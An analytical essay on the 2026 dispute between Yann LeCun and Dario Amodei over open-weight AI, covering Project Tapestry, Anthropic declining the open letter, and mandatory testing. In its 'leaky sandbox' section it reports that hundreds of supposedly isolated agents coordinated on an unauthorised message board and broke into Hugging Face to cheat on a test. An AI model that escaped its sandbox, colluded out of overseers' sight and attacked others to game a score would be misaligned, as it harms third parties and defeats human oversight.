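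By October LeCun had narrowed the claim. In Seoul he said that current AI reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is a large exception, since Anthropic had restricted its systems because of what they could do with software. A model that finds a software flaw no person knew about has gone beyond reproducing human knowledge, which a printing press cannot do.

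LeCun also said that nobody who buys a pen wants the manufacturer to decide what they may write with it. Xataka objected that companies selling proprietary services can dictate how customers use them and cut off access at any time. That is true, but it helps LeCun's case more than it hurts it, because a customer of a closed model rents a service, while someone who has downloaded the weights owns something closer to a pen. In June foreign customers of Anthropic learned that a government could end their access. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), an article about LeCun's keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week that month, called proprietary AI too expensive and too centralised for most countries to rely on. The ban was better evidence that it was too centralised than anything LeCun could cite in 2024.

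His harshest charge in Paris was that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". This was more specific than his 2023 accusation that Amodei was seeking regulatory capture, because whether a company has asked for a ban is a yes-or-no question.

LeCun also told Levy that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to open Llama 2, and that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had argued vehemently for it before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun's influence looks somewhat greater in this account than in the modest one he gave in Geneva, though both are his own. One reason he gave for leaving Meta was that his laboratory had been drawn into short-term work on language models and there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. That dispute over openness concerned scientific papers rather than model weights.

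### Project Tapestry

LeCun wants countries to have an alternative to both American closed models and Chinese open ones. In Geneva he had proposed that they train a model together. The AI Alliance (2026) turned the idea into Project Tapestry on 8 April and made LeCun its chief science advisor.

The project relies on federated learning, in which participants train on data they keep at home and exchange changes to the model, as in the DiLoCo procedure described earlier. Its planned structure has four parts:

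1. The consortium develops a base model centrally.
2. Each participant receives the base and trains it further on local data, such as national archives or industrial records.
3. Participants send back improvements to the base.
4. Each keeps its own data and owns the specialised models it builds.

The central base departs from the scheme LeCun sketched in Geneva, in which the countries trained the common model themselves. It makes the project easier to start, because a country with few computers can adapt a finished model. But somebody has to pay for the base and choose its training data. In its April announcement, the AI Alliance complained that the institutions that create today's open-weight models keep those decisions for themselves. Tapestry will have the same problem unless its members share control of the work on the base.

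The members' incentives may also conflict. Suppose the consortium has ten members, and one finds an improvement worth €1 million to each of the other nine. Sharing it costs the finder €2 million in lost advantage, but the group as a whole gains €7 million. If all ten members each share one such improvement, each gains €9 million and loses €2 million, for a net gain of €7 million. Each will still be tempted to take the others' improvements and hold back its own. The consortium could require members to share, but then it would have to decide which discoveries count as improvements to the base and which belong to the member that made them.

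In June the AI Alliance (2026) reported that 30 people from countries including the United States, France, India, Vietnam, Japan, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had attended a technical workshop in Paris in May. Participants included LeCun's company, AMI Labs, and Software Heritage, which archives software code. BharatGen, a government-backed Indian developer, agreed to lead India's initial participation and help direct the work on distributed training. Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT were also involved. The alliance claimed progress in adapting models to Vietnamese culture but gave no measurements.

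By then the project had an initial architecture and a plan for running the consortium, but it was still looking for researchers, data and computing power. Levy asked when Tapestry would happen, and LeCun answered, "It's happening now," pointing to BharatGen, the Emirates' K2 and a model from two Swiss universities. These separate national efforts show that several countries can build open models, but not that they can train one together. In October, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) described the method the project would use, which is as far as the project had got in June.

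### The letter that Anthropic did not sign

In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, led an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land counted 77 signatory organisations by 24 July.

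Google and OpenAI signed, although both make their money mainly from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline. Some people took this as proof that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He also called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

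He said he had two fears. The greater was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It would not matter whether that government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. The lesser fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would pursue the wrong goals. He thought open weights might be riskier in this second case, for the reasons he had given the Senate in 2023. But he argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

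Amodei asked for three other measures:

- stricter controls on the sale and smuggling of advanced chips to China;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow;
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

This answers LeCun's charge as he worded it. Amodei did not ask for a law against open models in his statement or his 2023 testimony, and LeCun cited no Anthropic proposal for one. Anthropic had supported SB 53, which leaves developers free to publish weights, and had given SB 1047 only cautious approval after it was amended.

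LeCun could still make the narrower charge that mandatory testing would keep the most capable models closed. A mandatory test does little unless somebody can stop the release of a model that fails, and Amodei did not say what should happen then. Suppose a model has learned how to help make a weapon. The developer of a closed model might pass by training it to refuse and watching how customers use it, but the developer of an open model should fail because anyone can remove the refusals. The same rule would then permit one release and forbid the other. Amodei thought testing should be used to settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research with the company AE Studio that might make them safer. But a person can sincerely oppose a ban on open models as a category and still support a rule that would keep the most capable ones closed, a result LeCun objects to whether or not it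 is called a ban.

Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it. He hopes it would, at least on biological weapons, because it shares an interest in preventing them. Until China agrees, a US testing requirement would delay American open models while Chinese ones remained available to download.

In an August post on X, Amodei called it a false choice to set fears of regulatory capture against the wide distribution of AI, Fortune (2026) reported. He tries to avoid that choice with his testing proposal. Like SB 1047's cost threshold, it would exempt models from start-ups and universities, so the start-ups LeCun defended would again be affected only through the large models they build on.

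### A leaky sandbox

In an interview with Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun called the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "totally preventable" (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said the agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing exactly what people had asked. OpenAI was supposed to keep them in sandboxes, or closed test environments, but he said these were leaky and badly designed. He had "zero concerns" about the recent run of such incidents and thought many AI labs lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

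He was right about the sandbox. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had sealed the test environment, as it should have. His claim about the instructions is much weaker. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had asked the agents to do well in a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked another company in order to cheat on it. They did what they were asked only in the sense that they were pursuing a good score.

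Even if the failure was entirely human, it is hard to reconcile with the rest of LeCun's position. He has opposed regulating research and development since 2023, and this accident happened at that stage, in a test inside OpenAI. A law that covers only applications would not have applied to the agents, because they had not been sold or deployed. A rule requiring developers to secure their models during testing might have.

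His low opinion of the laboratories also raises a problem for open release. If companies with large security teams cannot build a sound sandbox, someone who downloads a comparable model will probably do no better. Open release would multiply the sandboxes and leave their quality to whoever runs them. The best reply is that Hugging Face might have needed strong models of its own to detect and stop the intruders, and that a defender can rely on a model it has downloaded. Keeping the weights closed also did not prevent this attack.

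LeCun blamed some of the fear about AI on effective altruism, a movement that other opponents of SB 1047 had attacked in 2024. He called it "super toxic" and said Amodei was "totally into it". Constantin noted that Amodei has denied being an adherent, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views. The charge matters little either way, because the philosophy of people who worry about a sandbox leaking does not affect whether it leaks.

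In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued against calls by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow AI development. He said an AI takeover was science fiction because current systems are not clever enough to control humanity and will improve gradually in many fields instead of suddenly becoming superhuman. He argued that, with suitable safety standards, building AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to 박.

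LeCun was defending AI in general, but the last safeguard he cited works only for closed models. The comparison with aircraft is also still open to the objection Thompson had raised in Geneva.

### The post of 22 November

On 22 November an X user shared a video of Amodei warning Congress about open models. Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that LeCun wrote his best-known attack on Amodei in reply to this post. The Chinese news site 观察者网 pointed out in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that the video came from the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023, more than three years earlier.

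LeCun wrote that since GPT-2 Amodei had exaggerated the risks of AI "so that open models would be made illegal", which would leave Amodei in charge. He also wrote that Amodei had left OpenAI because he would not have control there, and compared him to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic. In another comment, he referred to a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself.

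His best evidence is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research. OpenAI at first published only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text in bulk. The next day, New Scientist called these fears exaggerated. Researchers at Cornell University later had people rate the credibility of the models' writing out of ten. According to 观察者网, the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI published in August scored 6.72 and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.91. The August version was nearly as credible, so withholding the full model after that prevented almost nothing.

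The episode shows that OpenAI overestimated a danger, but not that Amodei wanted to outlaw open models, since OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November, nine months after announcing it. LeCun also offered no evidence for his account of why Amodei left OpenAI. According to NDTV, Amodei says he left because he and his future co-founders had strong convictions about how models would improve with scale and what that would mean for national security. Outsiders cannot verify either account of his motives.

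The Ottoman comparison is also historically doubtful. NDTV noted that a press in Aleppo printed Arabic in 1706, before Sultan Ahmed III authorised a press for Arabic script in the capital in 1727, and that historians question some accounts of an earlier ban.

Amodei does not seem to have answered LeCun directly. On 26 November he denied on X that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, but he was replying to other critics, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. By early December he had published a second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five elements he wanted in AI legislation, according to *AI #197* by the blogger thezvi.

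LeCun meanwhile returned to the limits of language models. In an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported on 30 November, he compared the text used to train a large model with what a child sees in four years:

text: (2 to 3 × 10^13 tokens) × 3 bytes ≈ 60 to 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

He rounds both to about 100 terabytes and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His arithmetic is right, but he is counting raw data, and a page of a chemistry textbook would help a poisoner more than an hour of looking at a kitchen. The comparison may explain why robots are clumsy, but it has little bearing on the abilities that worry Amodei, which depend mostly on text and code.

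### What a few months are worth to defenders

The evidence from 2026 does not settle the dispute between LeCun and Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed much the same benefits and risks of open weights as the 2025 edition, and noted that misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent and trace, according to NDTV. LeCun tends to leave out the risks, while Amodei's statement acknowledges both benefits and risks but gives the risks far more space.

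The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, close to the general lag of about four months. Open models can therefore hack too, and anyone who can wait half a year can download roughly what Anthropic gave only to selected firms.

Whether the wait helps depends on how long repairs take. If defenders need T months to find and fix flaws with a new model, and attackers get an equally good open one after L months, the defenders are exposed for

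T − L months, or not at all if L is at least T

Suppose a software company needs one month to repair a flaw and a hospital needs another five to install the repair, so T is 6. With a lag of four months, the hospital is exposed for two months, and with a lag of seven, it is safe. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, the hospital is exposed for all six months. The figures are invented, and the example holds only if no attacker gets into the closed model first. Under these assumptions, Anthropic has a good reason to limit the release.

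They also give LeCun a good reason to criticise how few companies had access. A software company that Anthropic leaves out cannot start until an open model arrives, and its customers are then exposed for the full six months. A foreign company that loses access because of its employees' nationality is in the same position. Open models are often the only strong models such defenders can count on.

The signatories of Huang's letter went further and claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely that it helps attackers more, and biology was his main example. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. If T is 36 months, a lag of seven months leaves 29 months of exposure, which is hardly better than no lag. That is a strong reason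 not to publish such a model. But if other developers reach the same ability within months, one company's restraint achieves little, and protection has to come mainly from agreements between countries and measures such as screening DNA orders.

Amodei wants rigorous testing to answer this question before release. Testing can show what a model can do for an attacker, but it can't easily show whether hospitals will install patches faster than criminals find flaws. LeCun's comparison with spam has the same weakness as the social network example he gave the Senate in 2023.

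In early December, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The circumstances were still unclear, but thezvi argued that some discoveries by AI could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Replacing encryption across an economy takes much longer than seven months.

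### What Anthropic and AMI Labs stand to gain

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and every good free model limits what it can charge. A ban on Chinese open weights would have protected the company, as Amodei acknowledged when he said this had never been his goal. Two measures he supports, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would also slow the Chinese developers whose models compete with Claude. He gives serious security reasons for both measures, but they would also benefit his company. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut about a week before Amodei's post of 26 November, so investors were now valuing its prospects daily.

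Commercial interest does not fully explain Anthropic's conduct. Google and OpenAI have much the same interest in closed models, and they signed the letter, though signing did not oblige them to publish anything. The American ban in June also hurt Anthropic directly. If its warnings were a plan for keeping control, the plan lost it its foreign users. Critics accused the company of helping to bring the ban on itself. The Financial Times analysed its public statements from 2026 and found that 5 words in every 1,000 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI, Ars Technica reported. The count does not show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

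In May, Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) quoted LeCun telling people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion in a single day, according to Kitson. The company builds world models for industry, and in Seoul he presented Korea's manufacturers as natural partners. His message that language models are a dead end and that useful machines will need world models is also AMI Labs' sales pitch, because customers and investors who doubt Anthropic's products have more reason to try his.

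AMI Labs also has a stake in the rules. Kitson described it as an open-source company, so duties on releasing models could apply to it once its models are powerful enough. It also takes part in Tapestry, whose parent organisation LeCun advises. A free base model would let AMI Labs combine a language model with its own systems without paying a competitor.

LeCun had held his views on openness and on language models for years before his company existed, and he gave up a senior post at Meta to act on his views about language models. He is therefore unlikely to have adopted these views for money. Much the same is true of Amodei, who was worried about powerful models before his company had any to sell.
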